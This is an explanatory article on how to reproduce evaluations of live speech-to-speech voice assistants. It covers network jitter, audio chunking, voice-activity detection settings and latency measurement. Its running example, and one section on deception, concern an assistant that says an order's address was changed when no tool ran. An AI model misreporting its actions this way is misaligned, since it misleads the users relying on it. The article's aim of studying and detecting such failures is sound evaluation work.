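# Reproducing evaluations of live speech models: timing, audio chunks, randomness and repeated runs

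## Live speech conversations and what it means to repeat one

A speech-to-speech model takes in speech and produces speech without relying only on a text transcript to link the two. Companies use these models to answer customer-service calls, and consumer assistants use them for their voice modes. OpenAI added one, GPT-Live, to ChatGPT in July 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026) and opened it to outside developers that September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). To test such a model, a person or a program usually plays the caller, the model plays the assistant, and someone scores the recorded conversation. The conversation rarely goes the same way twice. A tester can play the same recording to the same model on two successive days and get two different answers, and the model may pass one time and fail the other.

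A hypothetical shop has a telephone assistant that can look up orders and change their delivery addresses. A caller says, "I've moved since I ordered. Could you send it to fourteen Mill Lane instead?" The assistant should first call a tool, a function in the shop's software that rewrites the address, and then tell the caller that the address has changed. It usually does, but in 2 conversations out of 100 it says the address has changed although no tool ran, and the parcel goes to the old house. (This rate, like every other rate given for this shop, is invented.) Someone who has seen this failure once will want to know why it happened, whether the next version of the model still does it, and how often customers will encounter it. Repeating the conversation means something different for each of these questions.

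### From the microphone to the caller's ear

The caller's request lasts about four seconds. The microphone and its software turn it into samples, each a number that records the air pressure at one instant. According to OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live*, the default format is 24,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, so the request takes up about 192,000 bytes. The software sends the audio while the caller is still speaking, in blocks called chunks. A typical chunk lasts 20 milliseconds and holds 480 samples. GPT-Live accepts chunks of almost any size as long as the stream is continuous and in order. The sender also has to send audio at the rate a real microphone would, so it can't send a whole file at once.

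The chunks then cross a network, where the delay varies from packet to packet (jitter). Live audio often travels over WebRTC, a set of standards for real-time sound and video. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that WebRTC can stretch the audio slightly when packets come late and then speed up playback to catch up. The audio received can therefore differ from the audio sent, even if every packet arrives.

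In a turn-based system, a separate detector decides when the assistant may reply, usually through voice-activity detection, which repeatedly checks whether a stretch of audio contains speech. The default mode described in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* ends the caller's turn after a period of silence, 500 milliseconds in the sample configuration. With that setting, if a caller pauses for 600 milliseconds after "fourteen" to remember the street, the detector ends the turn before the caller has finished. Another mode uses the caller's words to estimate whether they are done. GPT-Live has no turn detector in the audio path, and its voice model takes in sound continuously.

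Many speech models convert audio into tokens, whole numbers that a language model can process as it does pieces of text. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mimi, the converter in the open model Moshi, produces 12.5 frames a second with 8 tokens in each frame. At that rate, the address request takes 50 frames, or 400 tokens. To answer, such a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next draw, so a different draw near the start, such as "Sure" instead of "Let me check", can lead to a different reply, sometimes one made without a tool call.

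In GPT-Live, the voice model holds the conversation and delegates other work to a second model, the backend. The backend selects the tool, the shop's application runs it, and the result returns to the voice model, which may have kept talking in the meantime. OpenAI's evaluation guide for GPT-Live gives the timeline of one restaurant booking. The caller's opening request ended 8.1 seconds into the recording, the voice model delegated at 8.4 seconds, and the assistant's "Sure, let me check that for you" began at 9.8 seconds. Later in the call, more than four and a half seconds passed between the second delegation and the spoken confirmation, which is enough time for a caller to say a good deal.

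Playback comes last and runs on its own schedule. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* notes that the server can finish generating a reply while the caller's player still has a second of audio queued. A caller who interrupts at that moment has heard less than the server has sent. OpenAI also warns developers that the time ranges on its copies of output audio do not indicate when the caller heard the audio, and that a copy of the input does not confirm that the model consumed it. To know what the caller had heard at a given moment, a tester has to track playback as well as the server's records.

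### Taking turns and talking at once

A half-duplex system, such as a walkie-talkie, alternates between listening and speaking, while a full-duplex system, such as an ordinary telephone, can do both at the same time.

The first ChatGPT voice mode chained three models, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled audio within a single model but still waited for the user to stop talking. It detected this by silence, so a short pause or background noise could make it start talking at the wrong moment. GPT-Live receives audio while it produces audio. According to OpenAI, the model either speaks, keeps listening, pauses, interrupts or calls a tool many times a second.

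This gives two runs more points at which they can diverge. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, connected full-duplex models to each other for one-minute conversations. Two of their three models produce audio in 80-millisecond frames, or 750 a minute, and speech can start or stop at any frame. The third, MiniCPM-o, chooses between speaking and listening about once a second. A half-duplex assistant has only a few such points a minute, one each time the caller seems to have finished speaking.

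Lu and colleagues note that more than a dozen recent systems are labelled full-duplex, though their abilities differ substantially. Benchmarks disagree about whether the label fits GPT-Realtime, the OpenAI model line that preceded GPT-Live for developers. *Instruct-FD* (2026), which tests whether speech models follow instructions about turn-taking, leaves it out because the user must signal an interruption explicitly and the model does not manage whose turn it is to speak. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) and *DUPLEXACT* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) test versions of it as full-duplex. OpenAI's interface does have a setting that lets detected speech cut off a reply, but the speech detector triggers the cutoff rather than the model. Either classification seems defensible. For someone repeating a test, knowing which component ended the turns, and with what settings, is more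 useful than knowing the system's label.

### Why a spoken test has no fixed prompt

A tester can save a text prompt in a file and send exactly the same characters again later or to another model, and it makes no difference how long the reply takes. Longer text conversations branch because the model's reply affects what the user writes next, but a tester can save the history at any point and resend it. Turn-based speech is almost as easy to repeat. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes how to add a complete recording to a conversation as a single item, and the tester can then request a reply to it.

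GPT-Live has no equivalent moment. It takes a continuous stream, the test program cannot pause it between exchanges, and an analyst works out the turns afterwards. A tester can load the earlier part of a conversation as text and stream only the latest request as audio, but according to OpenAI, this does not restore pending work or the session's hidden state.

In the shop example, the caller could be a recording that plays "I'd like to change my delivery address", pauses for 0.7 seconds, and continues with "It's fourteen Mill Lane." In one run the assistant waits. In another it starts speaking during the pause with "Of course, what's the new address?", and the recording keeps playing over it. A person would have stopped, listened and answered, perhaps adding a postcode that isn't in the recording. From the pause onwards, the tester can't have both identical caller audio in every run and a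 caller who behaves sensibly, because what a person says next depends on what they hear and when.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour under test. Dong and colleagues use plain recordings for four kinds of behaviour, including waiting through a caller's pause and ignoring speech meant for someone else, because the input audio fully determines the test condition in those cases. For four others, including stopping when the caller interrupts and resuming afterwards, the right moment for the caller to speak depends on what the model is saying, so nobody can set it in advance. The false address confirmation is similarly hard to test with a recording, because the assistant confirms only after collecting a name, an order number and the new address. By then, a single uninterrupted recording will often no longer be in time with the assistant's turns.

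Kim and colleagues measured how much a model's results depend on its conversation partner. The model being measured accounted for 74% of the variance in how often it cut into its partner's short pauses. The partner accounted for 65% of the variance in how often the model took its turn once the partner had finished. In another task, one model had to keep a secret, and it leaked the secret in 39% of conversations against one attacker and 63% against another. These partners were different models, so the spread is probably wider than a tester would see from one simulated caller (the program that plays the human side) on two different days. Still, the score depends partly on the caller, so anyone repeating the test has to reproduce the caller too.

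### Exact, input and statistical repetition

Exact repetition is a second run whose output audio is identical to the first. It is useful for debugging. If the assistant falsely confirmed the address in run 37, an engineer could reproduce that run with more logging, then change one setting and see whether the fault goes away. Exact repetition requires control of nearly everything. Kim and colleagues report it for PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o, which they ran on their own machines with a seed for each conversation (the number that fixes the sequence a random-number generator produces). Their third model, Raon-SpeechChat, runs behind a gateway with no seed setting, so a conversation between Raon and either of the others may not repeat exactly, even though the other model has a seed. Hosted services tend to give the tester less control. OpenAI lists the model, instructions, audio format, voice and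 delegation mode as fixed when a GPT-Live session starts, but the list doesn't include a seed. Even where exact repetition works, it can't be used to measure how often a fault occurs, because a hundred exact repetitions of run 37 are all the same conversation.

Input repetition is a weaker requirement. The model receives the same audio at the same points on its own timeline, measured by how much audio it has received so far rather than by clock time, and its output may differ. This is the kind of repetition that matters for comparing versions. If the new version of the shop's assistant gives a false confirmation and the old one does not, input repetition rules out the caller as the cause. It does not show that the new version is worse, because either version might have behaved differently on another random draw, so the comparison needs several runs of each version.

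Published claims of reproducibility often fall short of this. Ray and colleagues fix a seed for each task, which determines when background noise and dropped audio occur. They describe the remaining randomness of the language models as the only limit on full reproducibility. That limit is large, because one of those models writes the caller's lines. Two runs from the same seed have the same schedule of disturbances, but once the conversation has branched, they may not share a single sentence from the caller.

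Statistical repetition means that a second set of runs produces rates that agree with those of the first within the stated uncertainty, even if no individual conversation recurs. It answers the question about customers, which is how often the behavior occurs, and readers of a published result usually need it too. OpenAI advises developers to run representative scenarios multiple times, because voice models are nondeterministic, and to report sample counts beside the completion rates. The stated uncertainty is essential to the definition because small sets can differ by chance. At the invented rate of 2 false confirmations in 100 runs, a set of 20 independent runs has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. A tester who saw one in the first set and none in the second therefore can't conclude that the results conflict or that the system improved.

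### When the assistant says it is done and it is not

The shop is invented, but real voice assistants have failed in this way. Ray and colleagues tested voice assistants from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks with a simulated caller, and two raters then identified the first critical error in each of 91 failed conversations. In one, the assistant said "I've updated your shipping address" but had made no tool call. The raters attributed 12 of the 91 failures to hallucination by the assistant, which here means stating something with no basis in what had happened. We can't use this count to estimate how often the shop's assistant would fail this way, because the raters looked only at failures, the tasks were chosen because voice assistants did badly on them, and hallucination can cover more than false confirmations.

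A false confirmation sounds just like a true one, so the scorer has to compare what the assistant said with the tool log and the final state of the order. A missing tool call is not sufficient evidence of failure. In the restaurant booking that OpenAI published, the assistant made one of the two tool calls that the scenario listed, and the run still passed because the reservation existed and matched the request. In the shop, the failure is that the assistant says the address has changed while the order still has the old one.

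A false confirmation does not by itself prove intent to deceive. "I've updated your address" is a very common sentence at that point in a service call, so a model that generates likely continuations may produce it whether or not a tool has run. In a system with two models, the voice model may speak before the backend has reported. OpenAI's sample instructions for an appointment assistant guard against this by forbidding the voice model to claim a booking before the backend confirms it. The raters called these errors hallucinations, but their list of error types had no entry for deception, so the label does not rule it out. Better evidence would come from running the same caller audio many times and changing only whether the assistant has something to gain by hiding a failure. If false confirmations became clearly more common when it did, the explanations that don't involve deception would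 start to look inadequate.

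## Network delay, buffering and slow computation

Two runs can diverge before the model samples its first token. The tester may play the same recording on Monday and Tuesday, but if the network delays a fifth of a second of it on Tuesday, just as the caller pauses after "fourteen", the shop's assistant receives different input. The reply can also be delayed on its way back to the caller, and the server can fall behind if the model takes longer to process a stretch of audio than the audio lasts.

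### Delay, jitter and packet loss

A constant network delay shifts every packet by the same amount, so a fixed recording still gives the model the same input in every run, only later. The delay matters when the caller reacts to what they hear. Suppose the assistant starts its answer 700 milliseconds after the caller's last word arrives, and the network adds 150 milliseconds each way. The caller then hears nothing for one second. A caller who loses patience after 900 milliseconds says "Hello?" while the answer is already on its way, and the two overlap. Without the network delay, the caller would have heard the answer before losing patience.

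In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-Live with two systems that chain speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis. They found that the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service took about 1,367 milliseconds and hardly varied. Distance alone would not explain a delay of more than a second, so most of it presumably arises inside the service.

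Jitter has a standard measure. Schulzrinne (2003), in *RFC 3550*, the specification of the protocol that carries WebRTC's audio, defines D as the difference between the transit times of two successive packets. If packet i leaves at S_i and arrives at R_i, then

D = (R_j − S_j) − (R_i − S_i)

A constant delay cancels out of this difference. The receiver updates a running estimate J with every packet:

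J ← J + (|D| − J)/16

Suppose four packets take 50, 50, 66 and 50 milliseconds to cross. The values of D are 0, 16 and −16. J starts at 0, stays there after the first value, rises to 1 after the second, and reaches 1 + (16 − 1)/16, or about 1.9 milliseconds, after the third. Schulzrinne chose a sixteenth because it suppresses noise while letting the estimate converge reasonably fast.

That smoothing makes it harder to explain a single odd conversation. One packet that arrives 300 milliseconds late raises J to only about 36 milliseconds, and J falls by roughly half after 11 punctual packets, or 220 milliseconds of audio. Receivers in a small session report the current value about every five seconds, so a stall that made the assistant talk over the caller may not show up in the reports. A log of every packet's arrival time is a much better record.

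How much jitter harms a model depends on its task. *Sema* (2026) argues that models that process an ordered sequence of events, with no internal clock, should tolerate it well. With 200 milliseconds of jitter, a speech recogniser's word error rate rose only from 2.7% to 3.2%, while a computed estimate of how listeners would rate the sound fell from 4.3 to 2.6. This is evidence about word recognition, though, and turn-taking is more fragile. With the 500-millisecond silence setting, a caller's 400-millisecond pause does not end the turn. But if a packet arrives late and the receiver inserts 150 milliseconds of silence to cover for it, the pause grows to 550 milliseconds and the turn ends.

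Packet loss removes audio. Losing one 20-millisecond packet rarely matters, but real networks tend to lose packets in bursts, and a burst can cut "fourteen" to "four". Ray and colleagues simulate these bursts by cutting 150 milliseconds at a time. OpenAI's evaluation guide includes a test in which short silences replace parts of a booking request. The assistant should complete the correct booking or ask the caller to clarify, and it fails if it guesses.

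The usual loss count can be zero even when some audio never reached the model. Under Schulzrinne's definition, a packet that arrives late counts as received, even if the receiving software discards it because it came too late to use.

Packet loss can also slow some systems much more than others. Agora's *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) reports tests of the ChatGPT app on an iPhone, with 30 trials per condition. Dropping 10% of the packets sent from the phone added 314 milliseconds to GPT-Live's median response time and 2,448 milliseconds to Advanced Voice Mode's. The medians had been 205 milliseconds apart on a clean network, so the loss widened the gap to more than two seconds. Agora sells network services for voice agents, as the article discloses, and it tested one phone in one place during launch week. It also couldn't tell how much of the difference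 came from the model and how much from the app's handling of lost packets. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss as noise, so two laboratories with different connections could report very different margins between the same two products.

### WebRTC and WebSocket

A WebSocket connection normally runs over TCP, which numbers the data, resends anything lost and delivers everything in order. Every byte of the caller's request arrives, but when a packet is lost, the receiver holds everything behind it until the replacement arrives, then releases it in a burst. WebRTC prioritizes timely playback. Its receiver stretches late audio and may also fill in a few missing milliseconds or discard a packet that arrives too late to play.

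Over WebSocket, the service receives the same bytes in every run, which is necessary for repeating an input, but the tester can't be sure when they arrive. OpenAI doesn't acknowledge audio sent to GPT-Live this way. Over WebRTC, the timing stays closer to real time, but the stretching and filling of the audio can vary from run to run. WebSocket over a good wired connection seems better for comparing two versions of a model on the same input. A test of what customers experience should use the connection they use.

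The choice also affects the logs. OpenAI's *Connect a browser to GPT-Live* recommends WebRTC even between servers, and explains that sound travels on media tracks while transcripts and tool events travel on a separate data channel. The two can arrive out of order. If the shop's log shows "I've updated your address" before the tool result, that order may reflect only which channel was faster. To establish whether the assistant spoke too soon, the tester needs to compare the recorded audio with the time at which the shop's own software changed the order.

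### Playback and interruptions

The caller's player also deliberately delays the start of playback, holding some audio in a playback buffer so that late packets don't leave gaps. *The Model in the Middle* (Liu, Li and Qiu, 2026) shows that if the first chunk arrives at time t₀, lasts d₀ and waits b₀ in the buffer, the next chunk is due at t₀ + b₀ + d₀. With 200-millisecond chunks and a 100-millisecond buffer, the next chunk has to arrive within 300 milliseconds of the first. If it takes 340 milliseconds, the caller hears a 40-millisecond gap. A larger buffer would prevent the gap but delay the start of the reply.

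A barge-in is speech that begins while the other side is talking and tries to take the turn. The assistant keeps talking until the barge-in has reached the model and passed through it. Liu and colleagues measured this delay with the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 on four simulated networks. It was 543 milliseconds on the best network, which had a round trip of 20 milliseconds, then 687 and 1,203 on the next two and 5,041 on the worst. In their illustration, the late interruption left the model answering a question the user had already dropped. The worst network's round trip was only 140 milliseconds longer than the best one's, so most of the additional four and a half seconds must have another cause. The likely cause is data queuing on a link with an eighth of the bandwidth, but Liu and colleagues changed bandwidth, delay and jitter together, so their effects can't be separated.

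An interruption also changes the conversation history from which the model continues. When detected speech cuts off a reply in OpenAI's older Realtime interface, the part the caller didn't hear should also come out of that history. According to OpenAI, the server manages the output buffer over WebRTC, so it can track how much has played and remove the rest itself. Over WebSocket, the client has to stop playback and tell the server how many milliseconds it played. The server then cuts the audio at that point and removes the text of the unplayed part, but it can't align text and audio precisely enough to provide a transcript that ends on the right word.

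Suppose the shop's assistant generates this seven-second reply: "I can send it to fourteen Mill Lane. It would then arrive on Friday instead of tomorrow. Shall I go ahead?" Two seconds in, just after the street name, the caller interrupts with "Yes, that's right." If the client reports that it played 2,000 milliseconds, the history ends at the address, and the "yes" confirms the address. If the client reports nothing, the history includes "Shall I go ahead?", and the same "yes" looks like consent to a later delivery the caller hasn't heard about. The assistant might ask again in the first case and change the order in the second, even though the model's audio and the caller's audio were identical up to that point.

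A test program has no loudspeaker, so if it saves each chunk as it arrives, it may wrongly treat the whole reply as heard as soon as the server has sent it. The program needs a simulated player that releases audio at normal playback speed.

OpenAI's test harness for GPT-Live has to build such a timeline itself, because the output audio sent over WebSocket has no timestamps and no event marks its end. The harness relays audio between the simulated caller and the assistant in evenly paced 20-millisecond frames. It builds a 400-millisecond playback reserve at startup and refills it during silences, waiting no more than 400 milliseconds each time. It measures response latency on this buffered timeline, and OpenAI cautions that the result is "not a model-only measurement."

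For the restaurant booking, OpenAI reports a response latency of 1.51 seconds, the average of the three waits in its transcript (1.7, 1.8 and 1.04 seconds). Each wait may include some of the reserve as well as the network delay. Someone who repeated the test with a smaller reserve could therefore report a lower latency with the same model. The simulated caller would also hear each reply sooner and might speak at a different moment.

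### When computation falls behind

Many full-duplex models process audio in chunks of fixed length, and they have to finish one before the next arrives. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decode Before You Hear*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. If b_t is the backlog after chunk t and ℓ_t is the time needed to compute that chunk once its audio has arrived, then

b_t = max(0, b_(t−1) + ℓ_t − chunk duration)

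with b_0 = 0. The following example uses chunks of 200 milliseconds.

| Chunk | Computing time (ms) | Calculation | Backlog (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 + 150 − 200 = −50 | 0 |
| 2 | 350 | 0 + 350 − 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 250 | 150 + 250 − 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 + 100 − 200 | 100 |

The 50 milliseconds left over from chunk 1 don't reduce later delays, because an ordinary model can't process audio that hasn't arrived. Chunk 4 needs only half its allotted time, yet the model still finishes it 100 milliseconds late. If the caller says "Wait!" during chunk 4, the model starts processing the word 200 milliseconds later than it could have.

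Bian and colleagues ran four models with one-second chunks, one conversation at a time, on a single A100 graphics processor. The processor was idle for 70% to 89% of each listening chunk. Tool calls took 1.8 to 2.6 seconds, so every one missed its deadline. On the tool-use recordings, Streaming SLM fell as much as 2.6 seconds behind the caller and was more than a second behind at some point in 35% of its sessions. LWS, which can write text alongside its speech, fell up to 4.0 seconds behind. Realtime-Venus made no tool calls on these recordings and never lagged by more than 108 milliseconds. If the shop's assistant ran on a model like Streaming SLM, it would therefore tend to fall behind while changing the address, which is also when a false confirmation is possible.

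A backlog can change what the model takes in as well as when it speaks, because a tool call's result enters the first chunk that starts after the result comes back. In an example from the same paper, a tool call that takes 2.6 seconds to generate pushes its result from the fifth chunk to the seventh, and the spoken answer starts 2.2 seconds later, a delay in which the caller may well say something.

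To reduce lag, Bian and colleagues propose drafting each chunk in advance, on the assumption that the caller will be silent, and checking the draft when the audio arrives. This reduced the maximum lag by 94% on average without retraining the models. Reproducing a model's timing therefore requires knowing the serving software and hardware as well as the model's name. Bian and colleagues warn that their latencies would differ on another machine or under another processor load.

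### Latency figures for hosted models

With a hosted model, the tester usually can't observe the computing time. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 100 recordings to six voice systems whose tools ran locally and answered at once. They say this design ensures that the measured latency reflects only the model's processing, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that the latencies of proprietary models include unpredictable network overhead and varying server load, even though all the cloud tests ran from one region over fast connections. This caution seems right, and it matters more for some of their comparisons than for others. Grok took 6.65 seconds on average to complete a task and GPT-Realtime took 6.89, a difference that a change in server load might reverse. Gemini Live 3.1 took 4.25 seconds, and server load would have to be very uneven to account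 for that lead.

Load causes such delays. Uberti and Malkani describe a trial in which OpenAI sent a growing share of real voice traffic through GPT-Live without letting users hear its replies. A supporting component reached capacity earlier than expected from load tests, requests piled up, and the delays compounded. Routing conversations to distant servers also added delay.

A latency figure is hard to reproduce unless its publisher states when timing started and stopped. Published response times for GPT-Live range from 0.8 seconds (OpenAI) through about 1.1 (Agora) to 2.4 (Popoca Moran and colleagues), and they could all be right. Agora timed the first sound of any kind from the ChatGPT app, including phrases such as "let me check that". Popoca Moran and colleagues timed the first substantive reply to reach a program connected over WebSocket. By GPT-Live's own timestamps, the model in their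 test began to answer after 0.8 seconds, which matches OpenAI's figure, and most of the remaining wait was the round trip through the service. They also checked the latencies reported by the two chained systems, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. These were 9% and 22% shorter than the listener's wait, because each framework measures from when it detects the end of speech to when it releases the reply, before the audio has travelled to the listener.

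### A procedure for timing a test

The sender should time every frame from the start of the call, so that frame n leaves at n × 20 milliseconds, as Popoca Moran and colleagues did. A simpler program sends a frame, sleeps for 20 milliseconds and repeats. If each cycle takes one millisecond too long, two minutes of audio finish six seconds late.

For every chunk, the harness should log when it sent or received the audio and, for the assistant's speech, when the player released it. The same log should include tool calls and their results. All times should come from one monotonic clock, which only moves forward and doesn't jump when the computer corrects its time of day. The model's own timestamps shouldn't be used instead, because they can drift from the computer's clock. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that in a typical call, GPT-Live's timestamps gained 811 milliseconds on the computer's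 clock in 119 seconds.

The harness needs to be tested before anyone uses it to judge a model. The tester can replace the model with an echo endpoint, a program that returns whatever audio it receives after a known delay. If the delay is 500 milliseconds and the harness measures between 545 and 590, the path and the harness together add 45 to 90 milliseconds, and a difference of 20 milliseconds between two models means little. Popoca Moran and colleagues ran a similar check, using a simulated agent over the audio path of each system they compared. An echo endpoint on the tester's own machine checks only the harness, while one in a data centre near the model's servers also covers much of the network. Neither endpoint can detect buffering inside the hosted service.

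When comparing systems, the tester should interleave the runs. If the shop tests its old assistant from nine to eleven and its new one from eleven to one, heavy lunchtime traffic at the provider could make the new version look slower. Popoca Moran and colleagues compared WebSocket with WebRTC by alternating between them, with three sessions of each and the same four recorded lines. The shop can likewise run its two versions in pairs, a few minutes apart, and toss a coin to decide which goes first.

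## Audio chunks and voice-activity detection

Even on a perfect network, two runs of the same recording can differ because the service divides the caller's audio at different points. The model and any turn detector process sound in blocks. If the caller's pause after "fourteen" fills two whole blocks in one run and only one in the next, the shop's assistant may reply too early in the first run and wait in the second.

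### Network chunks and decision chunks

A test program sends audio in network chunks, typically 20 milliseconds long. The model or turn detector gathers these into decision chunks, and it can start or stop a reply only when a decision chunk is complete. Moshi and models built like it use 80-millisecond frames, so each frame takes four network chunks. MiniCPM-o uses chunks of about one second, which each take about 50 network chunks.

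The tester controls the size of the network chunk but usually not the size of the decision chunk. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference for the interface that serves GPT-Realtime, a client can put several minutes of audio into one message, but smaller chunks may make voice-activity detection more responsive. The service can't detect speech it hasn't received, so if a program sends audio half a second at a time, it may hold the start of a caller's "Wait!" for up to half a second before sending it.

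The longer the decision chunk, the more a small shift in the recording can change when the model replies. Suppose the caller stops talking 10 milliseconds before the end of a one-second chunk in one run and 10 milliseconds after it in the next. The model's next decision comes 10 milliseconds after the caller stops in the first run and 990 milliseconds after in the second. If the model also needs one silent chunk before it replies, both waits grow by a second, but the difference stays the same. With 80-millisecond frames, the same shift changes the wait from 10 to 70 milliseconds. A delay of one network chunk at the start of a recording can therefore move a reply by 60 milliseconds in one model and by almost a second in another.

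### The wait for an end-of-speech decision

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoulX-Duplug*, describe a module that adds full-duplex turn-taking to a half-duplex model. It labels each 160-millisecond chunk of the caller's audio, for example as speech, as silence, or as the end of a complete sentence. The module can't tell that speech has ended until a chunk without speech arrives, so the wait has two parts. Speech may end anywhere in its last chunk, and if every position is equally likely, 80 milliseconds of that chunk remain on average. The silent chunk then takes another 160. For a chunk of length C, the average wait before any computing is

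C/2 + C = 80 + 160 = 240 milliseconds

and individual waits range from 160 to 320. This matches the theoretical latency that Yan and colleagues give.

Yan and colleagues measured 205 milliseconds in English and 295 in Chinese, and they describe the average of 250 as close to the theory. The agreement is weaker than the average suggests, because the two languages differ by 90 milliseconds and the English figure is below the theoretical wait, although computing can only add time. The formula also leaves out 40 milliseconds of later audio that the module uses when it converts each chunk into tokens. Yan and colleagues didn't time the module directly but subtracted the delays of the language model and the speech synthesizer from the total response time, so an error in any of these would affect the result. The measurements support a wait of about a quarter of a second, but they can't confirm the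 formula to within tens of milliseconds.

The same formula gives 120 milliseconds for 80-millisecond frames and 1.5 seconds for one-second chunks, but it applies only to systems that wait for a silent chunk, which a full-duplex model need not do. Yan and colleagues report that the full-duplex model PersonaPlex responded an average of 70 milliseconds after the caller finished, which is less than the length of one of its frames. Shorter waits seem to lead to more interruptions, however. PersonaPlex also took the turn in 62% of the tests in which the caller had only paused, compared with 98% for Moshi and 35% for a system built on SoulX-Duplug.

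### Chunk size and recognition accuracy

Chunk size can also change which words the system recognizes. Most of the evidence comes from speech recognizers, which are easier to score than speech-to-speech models. *Oído* (2026) describes a recognizer that runs on a five-dollar microcontroller. On clean recordings, its streaming model got 3.43% of words wrong with the full context, 4.86% with a chunk-size setting of 32, and 6.14% with a setting of 16. *Efficient Streaming LLM for Speech Recognition* (2024) reports that a larger model's error rate also rose on every test set as chunks shrank from 2.56 to 0.32 seconds. But on the 50 longest recordings in one of those sets, a non-streaming model, which had the whole recording at once, left out many words and had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 2.2% for the streaming model with 2.56-second chunks.

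In *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026), the recognizer got 4.5% of words wrong with complete recordings and 8.5% with 768-millisecond chunks. Some of the additional errors were words and phrases duplicated at chunk boundaries, which never happened with complete recordings. In other cases the recognizer finalized a word too soon, such as "Iris" when the next chunk would have made it "Irish". When it could wait for one more chunk before finalizing, the error rate fell to 6.7%. Yan and colleagues likewise found that very short chunks often split words, especially in English, and make recognition unstable.

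Short chunks appear to be a particular problem for names. *Contextual Biasing for Streaming ASR via CTC-based Word Spotting* (Tsai, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested chunks of 160, 560 and 1,120 milliseconds on spoken requests that contained people's names. Shorter chunks made the recognizer considerably worse at the names. The loss was much smaller when the recognizer had a list of expected names and carried partial matches from one chunk to the next. In the shop example, the equivalent risk is the street name. If the assistant mistakes the street name for "Hill Lane", it can run the tool, truthfully confirm that the address has changed, and still send the parcel to the wrong house.

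The tokens a speech-to-speech model receives can vary in a similar way, even if the model produces no transcript. *DC-Spin* (2024) describes a speech tokenizer that can process audio chunk by chunk. Its tokens for the first few chunks may be less accurate than those from the complete recording, and accuracy improves as more context arrives. The same audio can therefore reach the language model as different tokens.

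All of these experiments changed the chunk size or the amount of context. None kept the size constant and moved the boundaries, which is what happens when a recording starts 50 milliseconds later. The errors that Jia and colleagues found at boundaries suggest that such a shift would change which words are misrecognized. It might hardly affect the average error rate, because a shift that keeps one word whole would split another. A benchmark score could therefore stay stable even if the address recognized in a particular call changed from run to run.

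### How a detector finds the end of a turn

The simplest voice-activity detectors measure the energy, or loudness, of each short stretch of audio, for instance as the root mean square of its samples, and count the stretch as speech if the value exceeds a threshold. They can therefore count a slammed door as speech and miss a quietly spoken "fourteen". OpenAI describes its default detector, `server_vad`, as based on volume.

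A neural detector is a small network that estimates the probability that a stretch of audio contains speech. LiveKit's *VAD and turn detection configuration guide* lists the settings of one such detector, Silero VAD, including a threshold for this probability, the shortest speech and silence that count, and the amount of earlier audio to keep. The right threshold may depend on the audio source. According to Together AI's *Voice activity detection*, telephone audio yields lower speech probabilities, and its sample configuration for phone calls sets the threshold at 0.01. If the shop tests its assistant with studio recordings but its customers call from mobile phones, the same threshold may produce different turn ends.

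A semantic detector also uses the caller's words. In the version OpenAI describes, a classifier estimates the probability that the caller is done, and the system waits longer when that probability is low. "It's fourteen" should therefore get a longer wait than "It's fourteen Mill Lane." Different detectors make different mistakes. On English test sentences, SoulX-Duplug correctly labelled 78% of the complete ones and 89% of the incomplete ones, while a slower system that transcribed the speech first got 96% and 77%. SoulX-Duplug would therefore leave callers waiting more often than the slower system, but interrupt them less often.

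Four adjustments matter for repeating a test, whatever the type of detector. The first is the threshold. For example, a neural detector might give speech probabilities of 0.55, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.46 for successive stretches of a softly spoken word. With a single threshold of 0.5, it switches between speech and silence three times. A detector with hysteresis uses a higher threshold to start speech than to end it. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.35, it would report continuous speech. Hysteresis should make runs more repeatable, because a tiny change in the audio is less likely to flip the result. OpenAI's and Microsoft's interfaces each offer a single threshold, so a tester can't see or set any hysteresis inside them.

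The other two adjustments are the required silence and the padding, which keeps some audio from before the moment of detection so that the model doesn't miss the first consonant. In OpenAI's events, the reported start of speech includes the padding and the reported end includes the required silence. With the default padding of 300 milliseconds and required silence of 500, a caller who speaks from 2.0 to 6.0 seconds should appear in the log as speaking from about 1.7 to 6.5. Measuring response latency from the logged end would therefore understate it by half a second.

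### Settings in OpenAI's and Microsoft's interfaces

Voice Live, a speech interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, can run GPT-Realtime and other models. Microsoft's *Voice Live API reference* and *How to use the Voice Live API* describe its turn detection, which extends OpenAI's. The table compares the two. The OpenAI column applies to the Realtime interface, not to GPT-Live, which has no separate turn detector.

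| Setting | OpenAI Realtime | Azure Voice Live | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | `server_vad` by default, or `semantic_vad` | `server_vad` by default, `semantic_vad` for some models, or one of two Azure semantic detectors | Whether volume alone or also meaning ends a turn |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.3 in Microsoft's examples | How strong the evidence of speech must be |
| Padding | 300 ms | 200 or 300 ms in the examples | How much audio before detection the model receives |
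| Required silence | 500 ms | 200 or 500 ms in the examples | How long a pause can last before the turn ends |
| Minimum speech | not offered | 80 ms | Whether a click or cough counts as speech |
| Longest wait for more speech | 8, 4 or 2 seconds for low, medium or high eagerness in `semantic_vad`; medium by default | 1 second with end-of-utterance detection | How long an unfinished sentence can delay the reply |
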